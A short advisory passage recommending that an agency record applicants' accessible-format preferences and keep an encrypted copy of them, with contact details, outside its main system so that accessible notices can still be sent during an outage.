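The agency should ask applicants in advance whether they want large print, braille, audio, easy-read text or a message to a relative. It should keep an encrypted list of those preferences and people's contact details outside the main system, or it may be unable to send an accessible notice while that system is down.
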